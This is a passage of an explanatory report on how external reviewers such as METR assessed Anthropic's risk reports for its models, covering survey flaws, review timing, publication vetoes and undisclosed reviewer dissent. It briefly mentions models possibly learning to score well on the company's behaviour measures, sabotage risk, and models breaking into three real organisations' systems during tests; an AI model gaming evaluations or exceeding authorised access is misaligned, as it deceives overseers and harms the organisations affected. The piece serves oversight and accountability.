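The second review depended on a survey that asked 16 Anthropic employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

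Anthropic may have been right that some of the people whose answers implied more risk had misunderstood the question, and misunderstandings are worth checking for whenever reviewers disagree. But it followed up only with those people, so if some of the other 11 had also misunderstood, nobody would have found out. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but warned that people may feel less free to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey.

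One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting that missing response as a negative one. This small mistake made an unclear result look unanimous. An accurate summary would have been 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing.

"Unlikely" was also the lowest answer available, and it meant any chance below 50%, so sixteen people could all choose it while believing the chance was 40%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people give any percentage. It also objected that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully replacing researchers, so a negative answer wouldn't rule out the danger.

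METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this largely on its own evaluations and on the public having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a sensitive field. With only Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR said that it would have been less confident about the sabotage risk without the first weeks of public use. Reviewers don't have that evidence before a launch, so one with the same doubts in early February might reasonably have flagged the model. METR's later agreement shows that such a flag could well have been a false block, but it doesn't show that the evidence at the time was good enough.

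The reviews came too late to affect the launch. METR published the first on 12 March and the second on 8 May. Under the current policy, Anthropic sends external reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and the reviewers then have 30 days to comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will therefore normally have approved the report before the reviewers receive it. Anthropic says it would like to complete external reviews before the board and the trust see a report, and may later require this.

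Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of either review. It didn't, and the only change it obtained was to the description of one minor issue, which revealed too much about the model's training. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. As long as AI companies have such a veto, readers can't tell whether one has suppressed a harsher review.

### The August report and its reviewers

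Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026 and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that the trust had the power by then to request an external review but hadn't used it, and thinks it should do so next time.

The report included a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern that Anthropic's training might have taught its models to do well on the company's measures of good behaviour. An AI reviewer can evidently criticise its developer, but it may share blind spots with the models it is judging. It also can't resign or speak to a journalist if the company ignores it.

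The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure in the August report. For 11 months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access. METR's review of the February report covered only automated research, so it didn't include the sections on biological and chemical weapons. METR might have missed the gap even if it had reviewed those sections, but a public review can reassure readers only about the parts the reviewer examined.

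MCNAIR later reviewed Anthropic's finding on chemical and biological risk for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It urged the company to develop new tests with outsiders, run more studies with human participants and arrange independent risk assessments. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for its higher threshold in May.

### What the labs don't disclose

No leading lab appears to publish its reviewers' individual judgments on a release, the number who objected, or how often the decision-maker overruled them. Outsiders can read METR's objections to Anthropic's reasoning in detail, but they don't know whether anyone inside Anthropic opposed the release of Opus 4.6. They also don't know whether anyone inside OpenAI opposed its two Astra decisions.

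Labs have some good reasons to keep reviewers' disagreements private. Reviewers may be less frank if they expect to see their names in the news, and attackers could learn from a detailed objection which safeguard is weakest. But neither reason prevents a lab from publishing the number of flags, the range of risk estimates and a redacted summary of the main objection, without names. It could do this for both the private verdicts reviewers gave before the discussion and their final ones.

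Without such a record, it is hard to find out after an accident whether anyone foresaw it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Members of Congress asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that this might happen. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they listed this question among those Anthropic had failed to answer fully.
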